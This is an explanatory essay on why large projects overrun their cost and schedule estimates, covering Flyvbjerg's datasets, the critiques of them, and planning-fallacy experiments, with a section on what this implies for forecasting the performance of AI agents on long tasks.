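# Cost and schedule estimates on large projects, and what their failures imply for predicting AI performance on long tasks

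## What does it mean for an estimate to be wrong, and why is AI brought into it?

Large projects such as railways, power stations and software systems usually cost more and take longer than planned. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reported an average cost overrun of 44.7% for rail projects and found that transport cost forecasts had become no more accurate over seventy years. Researchers disagree about the reasons. Some blame honest misjudgement, some blame planners who understate costs to get projects approved, and others blame the complexity of the work.

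People now cite the record of overruns on large projects in arguments about AI, because AI systems have begun to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Whether the failures of experienced engineers imply that AI will fail too depends on what went wrong in their projects. An overrun is less straightforward to measure than it looks, so the terms need defining first.

### Estimates, targets, bids and budgets

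Strictly speaking, an estimate is a prediction of what work will cost or how long it will take. A target is a result somebody wants, such as opening a stadium before the Games, and it may not be based on any prediction. A bid is the price a contractor offers, ideally low enough to win the job and high enough to make money. A budget is the sum the client sets aside, typically the predicted cost plus a reserve for problems.

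In practice, people call all of these "estimates". McConnell notes in *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation* that executives who ask for an estimate often want a commitment, or a plan for hitting a target. In *How Much Does a Vacation Cost?*, the software researcher Magne Jørgensen illustrates the problem with three imaginary families who each "estimate" $3,500 for a holiday in Paris and spend about $4,000. The 14% overrun is a disaster for only one of them. The first family means the most likely cost, expects an even chance of going over, and ends well within the range it expected. The second thinks $2,500 is most likely and adds a large buffer so as not to run out of cash, but runs out anyway and has to borrow from its embassy. In the third, the mother picks a low figure to restrain her family's spending, and is satisfied with the result.

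Real estimators are often unclear about what their estimates mean. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) describes a survey of software developers who had just estimated the effort for a programming task and were asked what their number meant. For 37%, it was the effort needed if nothing much went wrong. For 27% it was the most likely effort, for 9% a cautious figure they were unlikely to exceed, and for 5% the midpoint, with more and less effort equally likely. The other 22% did not know. If over a third of estimates assume that little will go wrong, many "overruns" are projects that had only the usual problems.

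This confusion has had political consequences. *Software effort estimation terminology* (Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold, 2005) describes a Norwegian survey that compared the effort software contractors thought most likely with the effort they actually spent, and found larger gaps on government projects than on private ones. A national newspaper reported this on its front page as yearly overruns of six billion kroner, and members of parliament cited the results as evidence of wasted public money. The survey did not cover budgets. Budgets normally include a reserve, so the budget overruns were probably much smaller.

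Grimstad and colleagues measured the effect inside one Norwegian company. Projects whose estimate was the most likely effort overran by 11% on average, while projects whose estimate included a reserve came in 8% under. Measured against estimates without the reserves, the second group also overran by about 10%. The two groups had predicted their work about equally well, but a ranking by overrun would have made the second group look better.

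A match between estimate and outcome can also mislead. One of the three researchers had worked on a project that was running two weeks late but met its fixed deadline and budget because the team cut back on testing. The schedule estimate looked nearly perfect, although the work it originally covered would have taken longer.

### The baseline

The usual measure of cost overrun is

cost overrun = (actual cost − baseline estimate) ÷ baseline estimate

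with both costs in the prices of the same year. The baseline estimate is the forecast against which one compares the outcome, usually the one in force when the project won approval. Schedule overrun has the same form, with durations in place of costs. Suppose a government approves a bridge at 200 million, and the bills add up to 286 million by the time it opens. Prices have risen by 10% in the meantime, so the actual cost in the prices of the approval year is 260 million. The overrun is 60 ÷ 200, or 30%.

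Most of the room for argument is in the choice of baseline. Suppose the project company drew up a new budget of 240 million after some design changes. Measured from that budget, the overrun on the same bridge is about 8%. If ministers had in effect committed themselves years earlier, based on a sketch priced at 150 million, the overrun measured from that price is 73%.

A similar dispute arose over two large sea crossings, the Great Belt link within Denmark and the Øresund link between Denmark and Sweden. Flyvbjerg and two co-authors calculated the overruns from the budget at the decision to build. *Megaprojects and Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Bruzelius and Rothengatter, 2003) reports that the links' management objected. The managers wanted to exclude cost increases from design changes that politicians had approved, such as those for environmental protection, and to measure from a later budget, drawn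 up after the project companies had taken charge. Their objection is understandable, since they had not been responsible for the earlier figure. But *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) gives a good reply. Decision makers can use only the estimate they have when they decide, so any later one is irrelevant to whether they chose well.

The choice of starting estimate can turn an overrun into an underrun. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports an average overrun of 16.5% measured from the formal decision to build, but during construction itself the average project came in under its estimate. Nearly all the cost growth happened before construction began. The paper also cites two cases in which overruns were four to five times larger when measured from the informal decision, the point at which politicians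 had made up their minds. Researchers can seldom date that moment, so they use the formal decision and accept that this probably understates overruns.

### One number or a distribution

Even with an agreed baseline, a single-figure estimate doesn't show how likely a project is to stay within it. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen illustrate this with the times of 1,000 drives from home to work. The most common time is about 30 minutes, but only about 30% of the drives take that long or less. A driver who wants a 90% chance of arriving on time has to allow 55 minutes, and a 99% chance requires about 70. The distribution is skewed toward long times because a lucky run of green lights saves a few minutes, whereas an accident can double the journey. Project costs and durations are mostly skewed the same way.

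Planners therefore name points on the distribution. The outcome has a 50% chance of staying within a P50 figure and an 80% chance of staying within a P80 figure. The "80" is a confidence level, and the Australian Department of Finance's *Defining P50 and P80* corrects the misreading of it as a margin of plus or minus 20%. The department requires a P50 cost at the first stage of approval for public building works and a P80 cost at the second. British project teams following the Infrastructure and Projects Authority's *Cost Estimating Guidance* (2021) present a range around a figure equivalent to P50.

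A P50 estimate has an even chance of being exceeded, so one project that exceeds it does not show that the estimate was wrong. The error shows up across many projects. If P50 estimates were accurate, about half would fall as the projects matured and about half would rise. The Australian Department of Finance concedes that this does not happen and suspects that optimism is the cause.

Some of the shortfall comes from adding up most likely values, even when none of them is optimistic. In *The world is probabilistic and skewed*, Jørgensen considers a software project with ten features, each most likely to need 10 hours but with a one-in-ten chance of needing more than 22.5. Five supporting activities, such as system testing and administration, each most likely add 20% of the time the features take. The most likely values add up to 200 hours, half for the features and half for the supporting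 work. When Jørgensen combined the full distributions and let the supporting work grow with the features, the P50 estimate was 284 hours. The project had only a one-in-ten chance of finishing within 220 hours, so the 200-hour plan was very unlikely to be met.

### The planning fallacy and the curriculum team

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, named the planning fallacy, which is people's tendency to predict that their own task will go better than similar past tasks did, even when they know how those went. They had noticed it in scientists and writers, who keep missing their schedules after years of doing so, and noted that it often persists even where people are penalized for underestimating.

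They traced it to predicting from the details of the plan at hand, which they later called the inside view. In their example, a building will be finished on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes or unusual weather. Each disturbance is unlikely, but the chance that at least one occurs may be substantial. With twenty independent disturbances at 5% each, it is 64%. People judge this combined chance poorly, and adding an allowance for slippage rarely corrects the error, because the adjusted estimate stays too close to the original. The alternative is the outside view, which means predicting from the outcomes of comparable cases without trying to work out how this particular plan might fail. Flyvbjerg later promoted a formal version, reference class forecasting, which bases an estimate on the distribution of outcomes in comparable finished projects.

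The best-known illustration comes from *Beware the ‘inside view’*, in which Kahneman describes a mistake of his own. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of weekly meetings, they had an outline, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to submit a finished draft, and the guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

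He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox thought about 40% of them had never finished. Of those that had, he could not recall any that took less than seven years or more than ten. He rated the present team slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own guess, which was as optimistic as everyone else's. The team discussed this for a few minutes and carried on as before. They finished the book eight years later, and nobody ever used it.

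Against a baseline of two years, that is a schedule overrun of 300%. Kahneman acknowledges that the story is limited as evidence, because Fox was working from memory, and he calls the closeness of the outside view to the real outcome a fluke. The outside view gives only a rough idea of the right range, but here that was enough to show that two years was far too short.

Kahneman lists divorces, illnesses and trouble coordinating with bureaucracies among the causes of the delay, and adds that the early chapters had been easier than the later ones. Hardly any of this was a mistake in writing the textbook. The team's very poor prediction does not show that it did the work badly.

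### The inference about AI

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and seeing the results of its actions. Given a bug report, it might search the code, edit a file, run the tests, read the failures and edit again. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and checks and runs it in a loop. Researchers often describe an agent's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task at which they predict it will succeed at a stated rate, usually half the time. They measure a task's length by how long it takes a human expert.

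The argument from large projects to AI agents is roughly as follows. A large task has many interacting parts, so a small mistake in one affects others, and a wrong assumption made in the first week shapes everything that rests on it by the tenth. People with decades of experience, and with money and reputation at stake, still run into this problem, even with seventy years of data on transport projects. The problem comes from the number of parts and the ways they interact, which anyone who takes on the task has to face, rather than from a human weakness such as vanity or fatigue that a machine might escape. AI systems should therefore fail as well, and on this argument anyone who expects otherwise is committing the planning fallacy.

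"Defeated as well" could mean any of four things:

1. People will mispredict particular AI tasks. A manager who gives an agent a database to move will guess wrongly whether it will succeed, or what the attempt will cost.
2. AI agents will fail more often as tasks get longer, whatever anybody predicted.
3. AI agents will mispredict their own work. An agent that has to say at the outset whether it can do a job, or how long it will need, will be too hopeful.
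4. Forecasts of AI progress will be too optimistic. The year in which agents can handle month-long projects will come later than forecasters expect.

The conclusion that agents fail more on longer tasks is about their performance. The other three are about predictions, made by different forecasters about different subjects. Any of the four could be true without the rest. For example, agents might fail at nearly every month-long task, as everyone expected, or finish nearly all of them but be very bad at predicting how long they would take.

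The record of large projects is also hard to apply to AI because the two fields count mistakes differently. When a construction crew finds that a foundation is in the wrong place, it redoes the work, and the bridge opens late and costs more. The mistake adds a few percentage points to the recorded overrun. When an AI agent makes a comparable mistake in a test and doesn't catch it, it gets zero under the usual scoring, even if the other 95% of the work was right, and it gets no extra time to fix the mistake.

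The contrast is not absolute. Some human projects collapse, like the 40% that Fox remembered, and an abandoned project has no final cost to compare with its estimate. Outside a test, a person can often send an agent back to try again. But any comparison depends heavily on how the work is scored. The curriculum team would get zero if it were marked at its own two-year estimate, but would pass if it were marked at year eight. Planners with flawless P50 estimates would fail half of their projects if each estimate became a hard cut-off.

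## How far do large projects overrun?

Most figures on cost overruns come from one group of researchers, led by Bent Flyvbjerg of the University of Oxford. They have been collecting data on projects for more than twenty years, and critics have attacked nearly every step of their method. The group's results have changed as its dataset has grown, but people usually quote the early figures.

### The main datasets

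The 2002 study *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* covered 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects in 20 countries, together worth about $90 billion. It compared each project's final construction cost, adjusted for inflation, with the estimate at the decision to build. Costs were 28% above the estimate on average, and 86% of the projects went over. Rail had the largest average overrun at 45%, followed by bridges and tunnels at 34% and roads at 20%. The common claim that nine out of ten large projects overrun comes from the 86% figure.

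In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) used the same baseline for 2,062 public investments in 104 countries. Average cost overruns ranged from 24% for roads to 85% for dams. They also compared forecast benefits with actual benefits, measured by use in the first year of operation. On average, rail lines cost 40% more and carried 34% fewer passengers than forecast. For roads, bridges, buildings and power plants, the benefit forecasts were fairly accurate on average.

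Only 327 of the investments had data on both costs and benefits, but the main results also held in that smaller group. In about 80% of investments, extra benefits did not make up for the extra cost. One exception was Denmark's Great Belt road bridge, which cost 45% more than planned but brought 90% more benefits than forecast and turned a profit.

*How Big Things Get Done* (Flyvbjerg and Gardner, 2023) draws on the largest collection of project outcomes, a database of more than 16,000 projects of 25 types. Only 8.5% of the projects met both budget and schedule, and 0.5% met both and delivered the promised benefits.

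Those two percentages are lower than they would be for any single target because a project has to meet several targets at once. Suppose planners were perfectly calibrated and every forecast had an even chance of being met. If the misses were independent, 25% of projects would meet both budget and schedule, and 12.5% would meet all three targets. These are fairer benchmarks than 100%, but the actual record is still much worse, especially for meeting all three targets.

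More projects keep to their budgets than the joint figures for cost and schedule suggest. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2024) breaks down cost results by project type, using a 2023 version of the database. Averaging these results, weighted by the number of projects of each type, shows that about 48% of all projects finished on or under budget. If these projects are similar to those behind the joint figures, roughly 40% of projects kept to their budget but finished late.

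The same breakdown weakens the "nine out of ten" claim. Of 2,250 road projects, 58% went over budget, as did 71% of 540 rail projects. Both are majorities, but well below 86%.

### Differences between types of project

The table shows some of the project types in Budzier and Flyvbjerg's breakdown, with inflation removed. The last column roughly measures how often projects go badly wrong.

| Project type | Projects | Mean cost overrun | On or under budget | Over budget by more than 50% |
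|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 23 | 238% | 9% | 48% |
| Olympic Games | 23 | 159% | 0% | 78% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 3% | 55% |
| IT | 5,403 | 73% | 59% | 18% |
| Dams | 334 | 71% | 26% | 35% |
| Buildings | 310 | 52% | 29% | 25% |
| Rail | 540 | 34% | 29% | 25% |
| Roads | 2,250 | 16% | 42% | 9% |
| Wind power | 82 | 13% | 45% | 7% |
| Energy transmission | 54 | 5% | 63% | 4% |
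| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 61% | 0% |

Overruns vary so widely that an average across all large projects means little. A nuclear power station is more likely than not to exceed its budget by half, while none of the 41 solar projects did. Solar and wind farms repeat one small unit many times, which probably helps keep them on budget. The samples at both ends of the table are small, so the exact ranking of nuclear waste stores and solar farms deserves little weight.

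The Olympics are the only project type in which every project went over budget. Montreal 1976 had the largest overrun, at 720%. Beijing 2008 and the 2018 Winter Games in Pyeongchang had the smallest, at 2% each. Budzier and Flyvbjerg suspect that the fixed opening date is partly to blame. A railway in trouble can open late or drop a station, but the organizers of the Games can't delay them or reduce their scope, so they spend more. Before the pandemic delayed Tokyo 2020, the average schedule overrun of the Games was zero.

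Inflation can distort comparisons between the Games' budgets and their final costs, because bid budgets leave out future inflation and final accounts include it. When Budzier and Flyvbjerg wrote, Paris 2024 had overrun by 146% in cash terms but 115% in real terms. The budget for Los Angeles 2028 had risen by 28%, from $5.3 billion to $6.8 billion, but in real terms it had fallen by 5%.

Researchers have much less data on delays. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) gives a preliminary average schedule overrun of 45% for dams, so a dam planned to take ten years would take fourteen and a half on average. Each extra year of construction went with about 4.6 percentage points of additional cost overrun. This is a correlation, and the causation probably runs in both directions, since a project that runs short of money often has to slow down.

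### The fat tail in IT projects

IT projects and dams have almost the same average overrun, but 59% of the IT projects finished on or under budget, compared with 26% of the dams. A small number of extreme overruns pull up the IT average. According to Flyvbjerg and Gardner, 18% of IT projects overran by more than 50%, and the average overrun among those was 447%.

To see what this does to the mean, imagine 100 IT projects with a budget of £1 million each. An average overrun of 73% makes the total bill £173 million. The 18 worst projects cost about £5.5 million each, or £98.5 million together. That leaves £74.5 million for the other 82, which is about £0.91 million each. In other words,

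0.18 × 447% + 0.82 × (−9%) ≈ 73%.

More than four-fifths of the IT projects therefore averaged 9% under budget, while the rest averaged more than five times their budget. Hardly any project came close to the mean overrun of 73%, so a manager who added 73% to every IT budget would budget far too much for most projects and far too little for the ones that went wrong.

Statisticians say a distribution has a fat tail when extreme outcomes are common enough to dominate the average. In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) studied this pattern in 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. About half the records came from US federal agencies through freedom of information requests, and the rest came from 29 firms that agreed to share theirs, out of 367 asked. The average project cost 1.8 times its estimate, but the median project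 matched its estimate exactly, and underruns were about as common as overruns.

The worst overrun in the set was on a small software customization job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000, about 280 times as much. Because the average weights every project equally, this one job added about six percentage points to the average overrun of the 4,677 projects with complete cost data.

For projects that cost more than twice their estimate, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that a power law fits the data well. With their best estimate of its exponent, the chance that such a project costs more than *x* times its estimate is

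(*x* ÷ 2)^−1.3.

About 41% of the projects that double their estimate therefore cost more than four times the estimate, and about 16% cost more than eight times. If overruns followed a normal distribution, almost none would be that large. *Regression to the Tail* (2020) uses a similar exponent to compare overruns with other extreme events, where a lower number means a fatter tail. The exponent is 0.7 for wars, 0.9 for IT overruns and 1.1 for floods.

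The tail gets even fatter among the most extreme projects. The exponent there is so low that the average overrun would be infinite if the pattern continued indefinitely. Real budgets are limited, so the true average is finite, but one more disaster could still substantially change any published average for IT overruns, even one based on many projects.

Most projects in the sample were not large, with a median estimate of only $0.7 million. The researchers also had to leave out terminated projects, because organizations seldom record what those finally cost, so the true record is worse than the figures suggest by an unknown amount. Even so, the typical project in this sample went to plan and a minority went catastrophically wrong, so the 73% average does not show that IT planners routinely fail because of complexity.

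### Software surveys and the Standish figures

The best-known statistic on software projects comes from the Standish Group, an American research firm, whose 1994 *Chaos Report* gave an average cost overrun of 189%. Jørgensen and Moløkken point out in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?* that government reports and companies kept using the number as a benchmark for years.

*A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, by Moløkken and Jørgensen, found that 60–80% of software projects exceeded their estimated effort or schedule, and the average overrun was 30–40%.

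Moløkken and Jørgensen's review gives the Standish figure as an overrun of 89%, while their later article gives 189%. The *Chaos Report*'s wording leaves it unclear whether 189% was the overrun or the total cost as a percentage of the estimate, which would make the overrun 89%. The choice of cases is a more serious problem. Jørgensen and Moløkken found that Standish had asked IT executives for stories of failure, which is a poor way to find out how the average project goes.

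InfoQ, a software news site, reported that Standish's average overrun fell from 189% to 142% between 1994 and 1996, while the share of failed projects rose from 31% to 40%. Some readers suspected that Standish had quietly changed its method. Its founder, Jim Johnson, replied that the firm had been worried too, had held back the 1996 survey to investigate, and had concluded that the industry itself had changed. He may be right, but companies rarely get that much better at estimating in two years.

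The 30–40% in the surveys is well below the 73–80% in the Oxford data. Part of the gap is probably because many of the surveys measured effort rather than cost. The fat tail could account for much of the rest, because a small sample usually misses the largest overruns and gives too low an average, but occasionally includes one and gives too high an average. Flyvbjerg and colleagues list earlier studies of IT cost overruns, most of them with fewer than 160 projects, whose averages run from 10% to 67%. The study with the highest average had only 72 projects, one of which overran by more than 500%.

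### The case against the Oxford figures

*Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2018) is the most sustained attack on the 2002 study. Its language is heated, but its objections are reasonable.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui argue that the estimate made when a government decides to build is too early a baseline for measuring overruns. At that point, engineers have usually not finished the design, surveyed all the ground or obtained firm prices. The estimate improves as they do this work, so a higher figure later may reflect better information rather than a failure. Governments also commit themselves at different stages of the design, and no international standard fixes how detailed the estimate must be when they do. A 30% overrun that is routine in one country may therefore be a scandal in another. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui would instead measure from the budget at contract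 award, which normally gives a smaller overrun.

Their second complaint is that comparing the final bill with the first estimate counts the full cost of any change in scope as error. After the original plan for the Blue Line, a light railway in Los Angeles, its builders added safer crossings, better pavements, new fences and improvements to nearby streets. These additions cost a lot, but the city got a better and safer railway for the money.

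The critics also object to the sample. The Oxford group's 258 projects were all those with usable cost data, many of them from other people's studies, rather than a random sample. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui argue that findings from such a collection can't be generalized to transport projects worldwide. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, went further and called the results methodological artifacts. In their view, researchers determined to find the planning fallacy will see it in almost anything a project does.

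The size of an overrun depends on which estimate it is measured from. Sizewell C is a nuclear power station in England. In 2020 its developer, the French company EDF, put the cost at about £20 billion. When the UK government gave final approval in July 2025, it announced an estimate of £38 billion in 2024 prices. That was 90% more than EDF's figure, although inflation explains part of the rise. The Oxford method measures from final approval, so it does not count this rise. If the plant eventually costs £45.6 billion in 2024 prices, the Oxford method will give an overrun of 20%, but newspapers could report 128% by measuring from EDF's figure.

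In this case, the Oxford group's "early" baseline, set at the decision to build, is the more lenient one, because much of the bad news may already be known by then.

### The replies

Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) answered in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* that the right baseline depends on the question. Judging a contractor requires measuring from the contract, but the Oxford group measured from the decision to build because it was judging that decision. This seems right, and it settles most of the dispute about baselines. It also means that the group's overrun figures show that decision makers had poor forecasts, not that anyone built the projects badly.

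*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* argues that many later additions to a project's scope are predictable. A railway will need safe crossings, for example, but promoters can make it look cheaper by leaving them out of the first estimate and adding them once it is too late to cancel. Planners call this "salami tactics", because the costs arrive one slice at a time. The argument is weaker for changes caused by a new law or a change of government halfway through. The datasets rarely separate these from predictable additions, so nobody can say how much of the average overrun paid for things that planners should have foreseen.

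The reply also cited Love's own research against the critics. In 2012 he and his co-authors studied 58 Australian transport projects, using the later contract baseline that he recommends, and found that 55 of them (95%) had overrun, compared with 86% in the Oxford study.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui relied on a more favourable report from the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, which concluded that most projects came in close to their announced costs. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found serious faults in it. Its researchers had assumed that the 68% of projects with no data on early costs had no early overruns. They had also removed 56 of the 542 projects in their main dataset as outliers because the overruns were so large. Cost overruns have fat tails, so leaving out the largest ones can make the average much too low. In the smaller set of 51 projects that the institute had researched by hand,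 65% overran, and the average overrun was 52%.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui calculated that the study needed 383 projects instead of 258. Flyvbjerg and colleagues rightly replied that a sample doesn't have to grow with the population, just as a poll in the United States needs no more respondents than one in Iceland. They added that any sample size is enough if the result is statistically significant. But a statistically significant result can still be wrong if the sample is biased, because significance tests only address chance.

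The Oxford group acknowledged in 2002 that its sample is not representative. It believes the true overruns are larger, because managers have reason to withhold embarrassing results and badly run projects tend to keep bad records. A set of Swedish road projects supported this view. The data came from the national auditor, so managers had no say in what to disclose, and overruns were higher than for the roads in the full sample. However, notorious failures also attract auditors, journalists and researchers, which would make the sample overstate typical overruns. A single comparison in one country isn't enough to establish which effect is stronger.

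### Closed data and open data

Outsiders could settle some of these questions if they had access to the Oxford database, but it is not public. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agree that such data should ideally be public, and explain that the organizations supplying it often insist on non-disclosure agreements. That is a fair reason to withhold a private company's accounts, but a weaker one for projects that appear in public records. Chapman (2024), in *Project delivery performance*, notes that earlier researchers at least listed the projects they had used, and that nobody can independently test claims based on proprietary data. Flyvbjerg and colleagues themselves rejected the Grattan Institute's main dataset partly because it belonged to a consultancy and nobody had independently verified it.

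Chapman, also at Oxford, used published evaluations to study all 138 major road schemes that England's highways agency completed between 2001 and 2016, and he listed each one. Because he included every scheme, his results don't depend on how a sample was chosen. Like Flyvbjerg, he measured overruns against the estimate at the decision to build. The median overrun was 2.4%. Total savings on the schemes that came in under budget exceeded total overruns on the others, and in the second half of the period the typical scheme came in 6% under budget.

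Chapman's data conflict with Flyvbjerg's less than they appear to. Chapman found that 42% of English schemes finished on or under budget, and the figure for roads worldwide in Budzier and Flyvbjerg's table is also 42%. Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of average, since Chapman prefers the median and Flyvbjerg usually quotes the mean. Chapman gives the example of 620 Norwegian road projects with a mean overrun of 7.9% and a median of 2.0%. The median is the better guide to a typical project, but a finance ministry that has to pay for all of them needs the total, and the median doesn't reflect the size of the largest overruns, which could ruin the ministry's finances.

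England's road projects may also be unusually well run. Chapman acknowledges that his results might not apply elsewhere, and they certainly don't apply to nuclear power stations. But his study shows that large overruns are not inevitable. He credits the improvement over time to better estimating, stricter approval and changes in how the agency bought and managed its work, although the study did not test these causes separately.

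Välilä, an economist at the European Investment Bank, accepts that the forecast errors are large and systematic but denies that they show the projects were bad (*Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, *Journal of Benefit-Cost Analysis*, 2024). Flyvbjerg and Bester had concluded that such errors probably lead governments to start projects that should never have gone ahead. But their data contain only ratios of actual to forecast results, which don't show whether the benefits were greater than the costs.

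Välilä's figures for the average project make the point. Costs were 1.43 times the forecast and first-year benefits 0.83 times, so the ratio of benefits to costs came out at

0.83 ÷ 1.43 ≈ 0.58

of what planners had promised. A project that promised £2 of benefits for each £1 of cost would then deliver about £1.16, which is a disappointment but still worth having. One that promised £1.50 would deliver 87p, and the government should have left it alone.

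To see how often each might happen, Välilä simulated 1,000 projects with average forecast errors, varying the discount rate and the size of the expected benefits. The benefits still exceeded the costs in 87.5% of cases. With the forecast errors of bus rapid transit, the worst project type, the share was 51%. These results depend heavily on the assumption that first-year benefits are between 10% and 50% of construction costs, and Välilä concedes that many big projects may fall below that range. The simulation therefore shows that overrun figures alone aren't enough to judge whether large projects are worthwhile, but it doesn't show that most of them are.

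### What both sides accept

Despite the insults, the two camps agree on several points. Neither regards the 2002 sample as representative, and both want larger samples and more open data. The Oxford group grants that the contract is the right baseline for judging contractors. Välilä and Chapman dispute what the overruns imply, but neither denies that many projects overrun. Even Love's Australian data show costs above the estimate far more often than below it.

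Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also agree with Flyvbjerg and colleagues that designs change, the geology turns out to be worse than expected, and the parts of a complicated project interfere with each other. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui treat these events as the cause of overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that planners have seen them all before, and that the cause is whatever keeps planners from allowing for them.

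## Why do planners predict too little?

Planners may allow too little for familiar problems because they honestly misjudge the work. Or they may understate the cost on purpose, because a low figure gets the project approved. Even if nobody is optimistic or dishonest, clients may choose the proposal with the lowest estimate, which tends to be one that is too low by chance.

Honest misjudgement, deliberate understatement and selection could all affect the same project, but each should produce a different pattern. Honest misjudgement should appear even in private tasks, where nobody gains from a low estimate, and better information should reduce it. Deliberate understatement should be most common where approval depends on the estimate, and planners should resist attempts to correct it. Selection should make estimates too low only among the winning proposals. Estimates across all proposals should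 be about right on average, with the losing ones somewhat too high.

### Honest misjudgement

Kahneman and Tversky suspected that people are more likely to neglect the record of similar cases when a problem looks unique, and that knowing a problem in detail makes it look unique. If they were right, the engineer who knows a project best may struggle to see it as one of many similar projects. The wording of the question probably matters too. People asked what a new product will cost add up the costs of its components, but they are more likely to think of other products that went over budget if asked by what percentage this one will.

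People also give ranges that are too narrow. If they are 98% sure that a range contains the answer, the answer should fall outside it about 2% of the time. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, it typically fell outside more than 25% of the time. However, weather forecasters' ranges for the next day's temperature were about as reliable as they claimed. Forecasters make the same kind of prediction every day and soon learn the answer, whereas someone who plans railways may see only a handful finished in a career.

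The best-known experiments are by Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis when they would submit it. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days. Their average prediction was 27.4 days if everything went as well as it possibly could, and 48.6 days if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. They took 55.5 days on average. Only 30% finished by the date they had thought most accurate, and fewer than half by their worst-case date. The averages understate the delay because they leave out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later.

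Students who predicted a longer time tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual days. The predictions were therefore a good guide to which students would finish first, but not to when they would finish.

Strategic misrepresentation is an unlikely cause here, because nobody's funding depended on these dates. The students might still have wanted to look efficient, so Buehler and colleagues ran a second study, this time of everyday tasks such as essays and bicycle repairs. They told half the students in advance that the researchers would compare their predictions with the outcomes. The warning made no difference. On average, the students expected to finish their academic tasks in 5.8 days and took 10.7. They were 74% sure of meeting their predictions, but 37% of them did.

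In a third study the students thought aloud while predicting. About 71% of their thoughts concerned how they would do the work, 3% what might go wrong and 7% their past experience. This is what Kahneman and Tversky would have expected. The students who mentioned the past were not reliably more accurate, but there were too few of them for a good comparison.

The fourth study tested this more directly. Students had one or two weeks to complete a one-hour computer tutorial and predicted when they would finish. One group predicted without any prompting. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such assignments. A third group also worked out what date this implied for the tutorial and described how they might come to finish on that date. In a fifth study, other students predicted when members of the unprompted group would finish.

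| Who predicted | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error, in days | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, unprompted | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Students who recalled their past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Students who recalled and applied it | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |
| Observers | 8.5 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 68% |

Recalling the past had almost no effect by itself. Applying it to the predictions removed the bias, because predictions that were too long now balanced those that were too short, but the average error was as large as before. The observers, about half of whom mentioned the other student's record, were too pessimistic and no more accurate.

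These results support Kahneman and Tversky's account of why people are optimistic, but they give less support to the remedy of predicting from past experience. The students remembered usually finishing about a day before the deadline. If they had relied on that alone, they would have predicted finishing the tutorial around day nine on average, but they finished around day seven. Buehler and colleagues acknowledged that they had no compelling evidence that people could use their recollections to predict more accurately.

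Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld, in *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, argue that people do consult their memories of past tasks, but remember those tasks as shorter than they were and so predict too little. They told students how long an earlier task, such as counting paper or writing an essay, had actually taken them before asking them to predict the time for a similar one. In another experiment, at places such as fast food restaurants and video arcades, they told people how long others had taken on average. Predictions became more accurate in all three experiments. This is a good argument for keeping records, since measured durations seem to help where remembered ones may not.

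People are not always optimistic about how long a task will take. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, studied tasks lasting between 1 and 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate tasks under two minutes and underestimate the long ones, both when remembering and when predicting. A general wish to be finished would not explain the overestimates of short tasks. The pattern looks more like guesses that stay too close to a middle value, which would make people guess too low on anything unusually long. This is only a hint about large projects, because the tasks studied were so much shorter.

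The planning fallacy is clear when people predict the date they will finish, but much less so when they predict the hours of work they will need. Nagase (長瀬, 2025) draws this distinction in a review of the research, *計画錯誤の原因と対策* ("Causes of the planning fallacy and countermeasures"). Suppose a student plans to write a report in 15 hours, three hours a day for five days, but loses the third day to an emergency. The student finishes a day late even though the estimate of 15 hours was right. Nagase notes that the difference between the two kinds of prediction counts against the memory explanation, since misremembered durations should distort predictions of working time as well. The difference also suggests that many of the students in Buehler's studies judged the work reasonably well but were bad at predicting what else would happen that week.

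### Breaking the task into parts

If people overlook parts of a task, making them list the parts should help. *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, by Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, describes an experiment by Kruger and Evans in which students predicted how many days they would need for their Christmas shopping. Those who first listed everyone they planned to buy for gave longer estimates.

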